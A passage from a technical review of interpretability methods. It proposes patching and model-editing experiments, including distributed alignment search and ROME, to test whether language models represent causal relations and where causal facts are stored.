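| Abstraction-sensitive heads | The location effect disappears for every food | The location effect survives for familiar combinations |

The experimenter should choose the heads using other scenarios, such as bumped tables and empty glasses. Otherwise, a head that links "on the stove" with "warmer" could again be mistaken for an abstract one. With the study's 16 foods and drinks, the test needs 32 prompts and 96 runs per model, plus runs with random heads from the same layers.

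## Testing for a causal model of the described situation

A model that treats soup on the stove differently from soup on the table may still be recalling word pairs, such as "stove" and "warmer". Causal relations, unlike word pairs, have a direction and form chains. For example, rain makes a road wet, and the wet road makes cars skid. Drying the road prevents the skidding but does not undo the rain. An experimenter can look for the same asymmetry inside a model by changing its internal state for "wet road", then asking it about the rain and the skidding.

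### Patching the middle of a chain

Suppose the base prompt is "Rain makes the road wet, and a wet road makes cars skid. Last night was rainy." and the source prompt has "sunny" instead of "rainy". Neither prompt states whether the road was wet last night, so the model has to infer this. The experimenter finds the part of the activations that represents whether the road was wet and copies only that part from the "sunny" run into the "rainy" run.

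If the model uses causal relations, a dry road should change its answer to "Did cars skid?" to "no" but leave its answer to "Did it rain?" as "yes". If it only associates the three events, both answers should shift towards "no".

A common cause gives a different pattern. Rain wets the road and makes people open umbrellas, so wet roads and open umbrellas occur together, but drying the road doesn't close any umbrellas.

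| State patched from "yes" to "no" | Chain: rain → wet road → skid | Common cause: wet road ← rain → umbrellas | Association only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Wet road and skid change | Wet road and umbrellas change | Both other answers shift |
| Wet road | Skid changes; rain does not | Neither rain nor umbrellas change | Both other answers shift |
| Skid, or umbrellas | Neither rain nor wet road changes | Neither rain nor wet road changes | Both other answers shift |

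Patching an event should change the model's answer about that event in every case. When the experimenter patches the wet road in the common-cause story, this change is the only sign that the patch worked.

Experiments on facts have produced the downstream half of this pattern. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) replaced the internal state for a country in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Two methods changed the answer about the country to "Australia", and one of them also changed the answer about the capital. But a country does not cause its capital, and a causal test also needs an upstream event that the intervention should leave unchanged.

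The experimenter should patch activations within the story, before the question. The attention mask prevents these activations from depending on the question, so the same patch can be used with every question. A patch at the last token, after the question, might carry only the answer "no".

The answer about rain might also stay the same just because the model copies "rainy" from the prompt. To check this, the experimenter can replace the whole activation at "rainy" and at every later token of the story. If the model still answers that it rained, it got the word by another route, and we can't infer anything about causal direction from the narrower patch.

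It is harder to interpret a result in which both answers change. A dry road is good evidence that it did not rain, so a model that understands the chain perfectly could treat the patched state as something it has observed and revise its answer about rain. Three sentences would help to separate observing a dry road from making it dry:

- base: "Workers found the road wet"
- first source: "Workers found the road dry"
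- second source: "Workers kept the road dry"

The experimenter patches the activation at "dry" into the base run at "wet", once from the run with "found" and once from the run in which workers keep the road dry. Both patches should lower the model's estimate of a skid. Only the patch from "found" should lower its estimate of rain, because workers can keep a road dry in any weather. A model that merely associates "dry" with "no rain" would lower its estimate of rain after both patches.

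### Scoring a small causal model against a network

Researchers call the general method causal abstraction. It has four steps:

1. Write a small causal model of how the answer might depend on the input.
2. Align each of its variables with some of the network's activations, or with part of them.
3. Swap one variable's value between two inputs in the small model, and make the matching swap in the network.
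4. Count how often the two give the same answer.

The swap in the network, an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a definite prediction attached. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, here called agreement:

agreement = swaps after which both give the same answer / all swaps

Mueller and colleagues describe it as the usual measure of whether a model's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. But McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers can analyse a network as a causal system without claiming that it forms causal models of its training data.

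For the rain story, let R, W and S stand for rain, wet road and skid. The small model is W = R and S = W. After the experimenter swaps W, the answer about the skid should match the source prompt, and the answer about rain should still match the base prompt. If half the prompts are rainy and the experimenter pairs them at random, three kinds of patch would score as follows.

| What the patch does | Agreement on rain | Agreement on skid | Both right |
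|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the whole situation | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Copies only the wet road | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A useless patch can therefore score perfectly on either question alone, so the experimenter needs to score both questions using the same patch.

### Distributed alignment search

The third row of that table requires a way to separate the wet road from the rain within an activation. Networks often spread a variable over many numbers, and each number can contribute to several variables. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, which depend on wetness (w) and rain (r), each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

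a = w + r

b = w − r

On a rainy night with a wet road, the activation (a, b) is (2, 0). On a clear night with a dry road, it is (0, 0). Copying a from the clear run into the rainy run gives (0, 0), which changes both rain and wetness, while copying b changes nothing. An experimenter who patched only single numbers would conclude that the model only associates rain with wetness, even though it represents them separately.

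Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this by rotating the activation first. Here the rotated coordinates are (a + b)/√2, which depends only on wetness, and (a − b)/√2, which depends only on rain. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives (1, −1), the activation for a rainy night with a dry road. The general formula is

h_new = Q⁻¹ [m ∘ Q h_source + (1 − m) ∘ Q h_base]

where Q is the rotation, m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates to swap, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts only Q, and the small causal model supplies the target answers.

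The original method required the experimenter to try different numbers of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS that also learns this number. The entries of m start between 0 and 1, and training gradually pushes each one towards 0 or 1.

### Alpaca and the price ranges

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Alpaca is small and old by today's standards, but the study shows how to compare hypotheses that all give the right answers.

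Suppose the base prompt has a range of $2 to $6 and a price of $1, and the source prompt has a range of $3 to $7 and a price of $5. The base answer is "no" because the price is below the lower limit. If Alpaca checks the lower and upper limits separately, copying the result of the lower check from the source should change the answer to "yes", since $1 is below the base's upper limit. If Alpaca instead compares the price with the midpoint of the range, copying the source's midpoint of $5 should leave the answer at "no", because $1 is $4 from that midpoint and half the width of the base range is only $2.

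| Hypothesis | What the experimenter swaps | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| Whole range | Both limits together, as one variable | 0.72 |

The results favour the separate checks. Replacing the trained rotation with a random one lowered agreement for the hypothesis with both limits from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best locations. The trained rotations also worked in new conditions. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 reached 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51, and one trained on "yes" and "no" reached 0.83 when the required answers were "True" and "False".

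Wu and colleagues also searched for alignments in a network with random weights, which could not do the task. Agreement still reached 0.69 at some locations, so the scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are weak evidence for the other two hypotheses. The random network's alignments scored zero in the new conditions, so those conditions provide a better test than the original score. But even an alignment that transfers could work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

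The method can test only hypotheses someone has thought of. It may also miss a variable that the network represents in a way no rotation can isolate. The variables in this study are steps in comparing numbers, so the study's success is not evidence about whether Alpaca understood causes.

### Stories, rules and graphs

Later studies have come closer to testing for a model of a described situation. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used interchange interventions on stories about what characters believe. In one test, the paper's hypothesis predicted that swapping activations would change the answer from "unknown" to a state such as "beer". Testing for a causal model of a story about rain and roads would require the same procedure with different variables.

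*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studied reasoning from stated facts and rules. The researchers corrupted a fact or rule, then restored the original activations of attention heads. Restoring them at the changed words identified heads that read the fact or rule, and restoring them just before a reasoning step identified heads that select what to use next.

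Some of the same heads might process "rain makes the road wet". But "if the road is wet, it rained" also works as a rule for deduction, even though it runs from effect to cause, so evidence that a model follows rules is not evidence that it represents causal direction.

Another possibility is that the model only replays sequences from the prompt. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (May 2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to distinguish such replay from learning a structure. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in a four-by-four grid or a ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks between neighbouring words. The model could predict a possible next word either by learning the layout or by remembering which words had followed the current one.

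The researchers patched the final token's residual stream from a grid walk into a ring walk that ended on the same word. They measured how far the model's predictions shifted from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. They also measured this separately for held-out grid neighbours, which had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. If the model could only repeat transitions from that prompt, the patch should not have shifted its predictions towards these words.

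| Patched after layer | Normalised effect | Contrast for held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The held-out contrast became positive in the later layers. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines learned structure with memory of transitions. They found that adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the preference 45 per cent of the way, compared with 2 per cent for a random vector, which supports a general grid-or-ring signal. The same method had much less effect on held-out neighbours.

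The held-out test excludes transitions only from the base prompt, so it doesn't rule out that the model memorised them in the source run, where a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average. The patch may have carried over a memorised next word, especially at layer 30, which is almost at the end of the network. A stricter test would also leave one link out of every grid walk. If the model then favoured the word across the missing link, it would be using the layout of the other words, because no prompt would have contained that transition.

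A link in these graphs means only that two words can follow each other, in either order, so the graphs are not causal. Without direction, a chain from rain through a wet road to a skid looks the same as a common cause in the middle with an effect on each side. The idea of held-out links still applies to causal graphs. A prompt could state that zory causes gwet and gwet causes qixy, without mentioning zory and qixy together.

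### Intervention and counterfactual questions

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares questions at Pearl's three levels about the same text. Its benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with one multiple-choice question per level. The first is about a cause or effect in the passage, the second about what a new action would lead to, and the third about what would have happened if a past event had been different.

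Averaged over all models and prompting methods, accuracy was 85.1 per cent on questions about causes and effects in the passage. It was 15.78 percentage points lower on interventions and 26.27 points lower on counterfactuals. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and small ones lowered the averages. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest, scored 93.5, 81.9 and 73.1 per cent on the three kinds of question, in the same order, without solved examples. Five students who answered questions on 100 of the passages averaged 95.8, 92.8 and 91.0 per cent.

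To prevent models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues kept only event pairs that three language models had judged causally unrelated without seeing the passage. This removes familiar causal links, but it may also favour pairs that have no causal link. In one published example, the question is why Aimery of Cyprus adopted the title of king in April or May 1196, and the official answer is that the Pope called him king in a letter that December, so the supposed cause comes after its effect. In the passage, "because" introduces the evidence for the date, but a model that simply looked for the clause after "because" would get this item right.

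Li and colleagues used gradients, not activation patching, to see which parts of the prompt influenced the answers. They multiplied each attention weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, then took the absolute value. Like attribution patching, this only estimates an effect from a slope. Because the result is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the connection helps or harms. They applied the method to 500 samples in which people had marked the relevant evidence.

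When Qwen3-4B answered correctly, the average flow from the evidence to the chosen option was 0.169 for causes and effects, 0.114 for interventions and 0.110 for counterfactuals. Li and colleagues infer that the model relies less on the passage and more on what it already knows for interventions and counterfactuals. But the correct options for causes and effects come directly from the passage, while those for the other questions are new predictions, so words shared by the passage and the options could explain much of the difference.

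They ran one intervention on the model, blocking attention from the evidence to the answer options. Blocking it in the first 24 layers reduced accuracy on causes and effects from 82.7 to 57.9 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy on the other two levels. Blocking it in the remaining layers had no effect at any level. This shows that the direct route matters for questions about causes and effects. The model may still use the evidence in the other questions, because the information could travel through other tokens, such as those of the question.

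Another of their experiments, which repeated the evidence in the prompt, is more relevant to causal direction. The repetition raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points, but it also made all three models tested more likely, at every level, to choose options that reversed cause and effect. For Qwen3-4B's intervention questions, such errors rose from 22 to 35. Reversed options mention the same events as the evidence, so we would expect this result if the models were partly matching events without regard to direction.

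### Changing one causal link inside a small transformer

The study that comes closest to testing for an internal causal model used a transformer trained from scratch. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, generated text in an artificial language from 59,049 structural causal models. Each causal model had four variables, V1 to V4, and a variable could depend only on those with lower numbers. The weight between two variables was −1, 0 or 1, where 0 meant no link.

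Some of the text listed the variables' values, often after an intervention had fixed one or two of them. The rest gave worked answers to counterfactual questions. The transformer never saw worked answers for 1,000 of the causal models. It still predicted the variables' average values in counterfactual questions about those models with a mean error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. It had therefore learned a general procedure from the worked answers for the other models and could apply it to causal models for which it had seen only the variables' values.

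Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained probes to read the link weights from the residual stream. In one example, they used gradient descent to change an activation until the probe for the link from V1 to V2 read 1 instead of 0. The transformer's answers changed to match the altered causal model's predictions.

This is a version of the upstream-downstream test. V1 has no causes among the other variables, so the new link should change V2 but not V1. However, the question already gave the value of V1, so the transformer could have copied that value. The researchers illustrate the change with only one question. They made it in layer 3, where the probe for that link was right only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They constructed the new activation by gradient descent instead of copying it from another run, so the transformer may never produce it by itself.

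No published study appears to patch variables in this way inside a pretrained language model while it answers intervention or counterfactual questions about a described situation. Starting with the three sentences about workers and the road would take little compute, because each pair of questions needs only two patched runs per source prompt at a given layer. Comparing "found" with "kept" would test whether the model distinguishes learning that a road is dry from making it dry.

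## Deciding whether a causal fact is stored at the located site

Patching changes activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. A stored causal fact must persist between prompts, so it must be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its activations. An experimenter therefore needs evidence about weights as well as activations to claim that a located site stores the fact.

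### Activations and weights

A model applies the same layer-5 MLP weights at every token position, including "icy", "so" and "car", so an effect in layer 5 at "icy" depends on both the weights and the input they received at that word. The useful part of the residual stream after layer 5 may also come from the weights of any earlier layer.

Probes and patches test a site's activations. Testing whether a change to the site's weights changes the model's later answers requires a separate experiment.

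### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to use activations to find the weights that store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a set of 1,000 incomplete factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject ("The Space Needle"), then restored one activation at a time to its value from a run without noise.

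The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored an activation at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The MLP blocks in between therefore seem to add something the model needs to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recognise the subject and output facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the final token.

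This evidence depends partly on the use of noise. Zhang and Nanda found that the middle-layer peak almost disappeared when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. They treat the matrix W as a memory that turns a key, k, into a value, Wk. The key is the MLP block's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. ROME first finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that k produces v:

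W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to limit the effect on other memories. The formula is easier to follow if C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Any other key k′ then has its output changed by

(v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

Suppose the first number in a value favours "slip" and the second favours "grip". We edit the output for "ice" from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

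| Word | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| frost | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| oil | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The edit also makes the model favour "grip" when the prompt contains "frost", because the key for "frost" resembles the key for "ice". An edit can therefore spread to related words without the model inferring anything about frozen roads.

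After ROME edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the right one for 100 per cent of the original prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the right answer still had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation of the tracing results.

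### Edit success does not follow the tracing

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, repeated it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. If editing works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there.

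They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

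These numbers partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

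Tracing was most informative when the editing task imitated it by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 per cent of the variance beyond the choice of layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose a model's logit for "slip" is 4 higher than its logit for "grip", with layer 5 contributing 3 of that difference and the rest of the model contributing 1. If an edit to layer 9 subtracts 6, the difference becomes −2, and the model answers "grip" although layer 5 still holds the old fact.

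Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so they could expect edits to work at several layers. But if edits succeed almost everywhere, success at the traced layer is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where activations carry factual information, and that it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average.

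In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether successful edits to a model show where truthfulness is located. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then changed those heads' outputs to make the model's answers more truthful. When they based the changes on average activations, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. When they instead trained the best possible change for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 single heads. Five worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though the probes had not singled out any of these five.

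Truthfulness is a general tendency, so more sites may control it than control one fact about ice. Still, an experimenter who edits only the located site would not find out if other sites worked equally well.

### Why causal facts fit this picture less well

A fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has a named subject and one right answer, whereas a causal fact joins two events, either of which may take a whole clause to describe. In "Rain froze on the untreated road overnight, so the car", no single word names the cause. The first clause ends with "overnight", and it would be strange to store a fact about ice under that word's key. The question "What does ice cause?" also has no single right answer, because ice has many effects, including burst pipes and cold drinks.

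Causal facts also run from cause to effect, but people can reason with them in either direction, predicting a skid from ice or explaining a skid by ice. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) uses the relation instead of the subject as the key. For a causal fact, the key would presumably be for "causes", so an edit could change many causal statements at once.

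When tracing is applied to pairs of events, the important layers have been less concentrated. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) used prompts such as "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", with the answer "live happily ever after". The researchers added noise to the first event, restored activations, and had two language models rate how closely the output matched the expected answer. Across 2,300 samples, the most important MLP layers were mainly in the early and middle parts of the model, while the important attention layers were spread through most of it.

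The study concludes that models store commonsense knowledge in a dispersed way, but its method could also produce this pattern. It selected the three strongest layers for each sample, so errors in the ratings would scatter the selections even if the knowledge were in one place. Adding noise to a whole clause may also remove more than any single activation can restore. Many of the 23 kinds of relation in the data are not causal, including the most common one, which describes what a person is like.

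### Editing judgements of everyday plausibility

The closest editing experiment is by Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. They had GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL classify statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" and "Sunglasses block sun" as true or false. Some of these statements describe a causal power, although none describes a full cause-effect relation between events.

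Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL did little better than chance, and tracing showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, it was right about 75 per cent of the time, and tracing pointed to early MLP layers. On one of the two datasets, the effect peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object. Because the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, it may reflect how the model learned to make true-or-false judgements, and the knowledge about soil and oil may be stored elsewhere.

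The researchers then corrected the model's mistakes by editing several MLP layers at the subject, the verb or the object. Editing at the verb worked best on one dataset and editing at the object worked best on the other. Tracing was again unreliable for choosing which layers to edit, because the best object edits on the first dataset used layers 3 to 5 instead of the layers around 12.

The next table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the right answer on that dataset to the original statement, to versions with one word replaced by a synonym, to paraphrases, and to related reasoning statements. For "Soil absorbs oil", one reasoning statement is "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil".

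| Edit made at | Original | New subject | New verb | New object | Paraphrase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 21% | 23% | 23% | 34% | 31% |
| Subject | 72% | 28% | 57% | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| Verb | 88% | 57% | 34% | 71% | 37% | 31% |
| Object | 75% | 58% | 54% | 28% | 44% | 35% |

The synonym columns show most clearly that much of each correction depends on one particular word. An edit at "soil" usually still works when the verb or object changes, but mostly fails when "dirt" replaces "soil". Edits at the verb and the object also fail when a synonym replaces the edited word. Edits at the verb also changed 42 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same, such as those about whether rocks absorb oil.

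The reasoning scores hardly moved, but this is weaker evidence that the edits were shallow, because some of these statements are reasons for the corrected judgement, not consequences of it. A model can learn that furniture makes no noise without changing how it judges whether furniture is inanimate.

### Knowledge circuits

A fact may also depend on several components, none of which holds it alone. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for sets of connections that were enough on their own for the model to recall a type of fact. They set each connection in GPT-2 medium to zero in turn and removed it if this barely reduced the model's ability to give the right answer.

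The resulting circuits used less than 10 per cent of the connections and kept over 70 per cent of the model's performance on the facts used to find them. The score is lenient because it counts an answer as right if it is among the model's top ten predictions. The circuits for four types of encyclopedic fact averaged 84 per cent, but those for three types of commonsense fact averaged only 53 per cent, and the circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored 20 per cent. Three commonsense types are too few for a firm comparison, and none of them was causal.

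The circuits included heads that carry information from the subject to the final token and heads that respond to the relation. After a ROME edit, the new information first appeared at the edited layer, and heads of the first kind then carried it to the final token. ROME can therefore use pathways the model already has. A new causal fact written at "ice" might reach the answer whenever a prompt contains "ice", but a prompt that describes a frozen road without using that word would need a separate pathway.

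### Edits that the model contradicts

More recent editing research still concentrates on facts like the location of a landmark. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) reports that an edit can link the subject directly to the new answer, regardless of the question. A model edited to say that ice improves grip might then mention grip when asked what ice is made of.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, looked for edited models that state the new fact and then deny it. They asked the model directly about the fact, then asked it to say more about the subject in a question that included both the old and new answers. Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself in nearly 30 per cent of cases after edits with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, and in 47.3 per cent after edits with another method, counting a denial in response to either question.

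Li and colleagues also made unedited models begin their answer with the false fact. Qwen-2.5-7B then contradicted it 95.6 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a sign of a basic flaw in overwriting isolated facts. But because the model was unedited, its weights still held the old fact. The result shows that the old fact was available, but gives little evidence about what happens when an edit replaces it.

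The researchers' solution, which they call "causal editing", adds a story that explains the change, for example that a diplomatic agreement moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. It doesn't edit causal relations. With the story in the prompt, Qwen's denials fell to 6.6 per cent. The researchers then trained models to answer as if the story were in the prompt, which reduced denials to as little as 1.8 per cent.

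### A protocol for one causal fact

To test a causal fact, an experimenter could edit the model so that it completes "Ice on the road makes tyres" with "grip" instead of "slip". The next table shows the results to expect depending on whether the edit changed the model's causal belief or only the association between "ice" and "grip".

| Test | Prompt | Changed causal belief | Changed word association |
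|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence | "Ice on the road makes tyres" | "grip" | "grip" |
| Paraphrase | "Once a road has frozen over, tyres tend to" | "grip" | "slip" |
| Reverse question | "Does tyre grip cause ice on roads?" | "No" | "No", or a shift towards "Yes" |
| From effect to cause | "The tyres gripped unusually well because the road was" | "icy" gains on "dry" | Little change |
| Downstream effect | "The road iced over, so braking distances became" | "shorter" | "longer" |
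| Counterfactual | "The road was icy and the car stopped just in time. On a dry road, it would have" | "crashed" | "stopped" |
| Same cause, unrelated fact | "Ice is a frozen form of" | "water" | "water", but "grip" may gain |
| Different cause | "Oil on the road makes tyres" | "slip" | "slip", unless the keys are similar |

The steps are:

1. Check that the unedited model gives the old answers, and record the logit difference (new answer minus old answer) for each prompt.
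2. Run the unedited model again with the new fact stated at the start of each prompt.
3. Edit the weights using only the first sentence in the table.
4. Run all the prompts on the edited model without stating the fact.
5. Repeat with several wordings of each test and with other causal facts.

The second step shows which conclusions the model can draw at all. The experimenter can adapt a template from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which begins "Assume that" and then states that one event causes another. For the tests where the answer should change, the experimenter calculates

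carry-over = (edited − original) / (told − original)

Suppose the logit difference for braking distances is −4 in the original model, 2 when the prompt states the new fact, and −3 after the edit. The edit raises the difference by 1 and the prompt raises it by 6, so the carry-over is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the carry-over for the edited sentence itself is 1.25, the model has learned to produce "grip" in that sentence but makes little use of the new fact when predicting how cars brake. If stating the fact in the prompt hardly changes the answer, the test is uninformative, because the model cannot draw the conclusion even when the prompt supplies the fact.

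If carry-over is high on the paraphrases, the downstream effect and the counterfactual, and the unrelated facts change little, this would indicate a changed causal belief. High carry-over on the edited sentence alone would indicate a changed word association. The result is harder to classify if the edit succeeds on the paraphrases but not on the downstream effect. The edit may have spread through similar keys, as from "ice" to "frost", or the model may have a new causal link that it does not combine with others. If the edited model also predicts that oil improves grip, the edit has probably weakened "slip" in general.

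The reverse question can reveal a two-way association, but a "No" proves little, because the edit may have linked the words in one direction only. Reasoning from effect to cause is a stricter test. An experimenter could also compare ROME with methods, mentioned in *COMPKE* (2025), that are designed to keep edited relations consistent in both directions. The experimenter should also ask the edited model to explain how ice affects tyres and check whether it contradicts itself.

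### From a successful edit to a storage site

Passing every test would show that the edited weights can hold a causal fact, but not that they held the original one. To test that, the experimenter needs to make the same edit at other layers, with the same limit on the size of the change, and compare all the results. If edits at layers 5, 15 and 30 all produce "grip" in the edited sentence, but only the edit at the located layer changes the downstream and counterfactual answers, that layer has some special role. The results have to be compared separately for each fact, because the same layer could give the best edits for every fact, regardless of where tracing located each fact.

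Erasing the fact is a more direct test of where the original is. The experimenter could change the located weights so that "ice" no longer favours "slip" over "grip", without adding a preference for "grip". If the model stored the fact only there, the erasure should remove it in every wording and in both directions, but leave the fact that ice is frozen water. If the model still completes "Once a road has frozen over, tyres tend to" with "slip", it has another copy of the fact or another way to derive it. Repeating the erasure at other layers is an essential control, because an edit there could suppress the answer and leave the stored fact intact.
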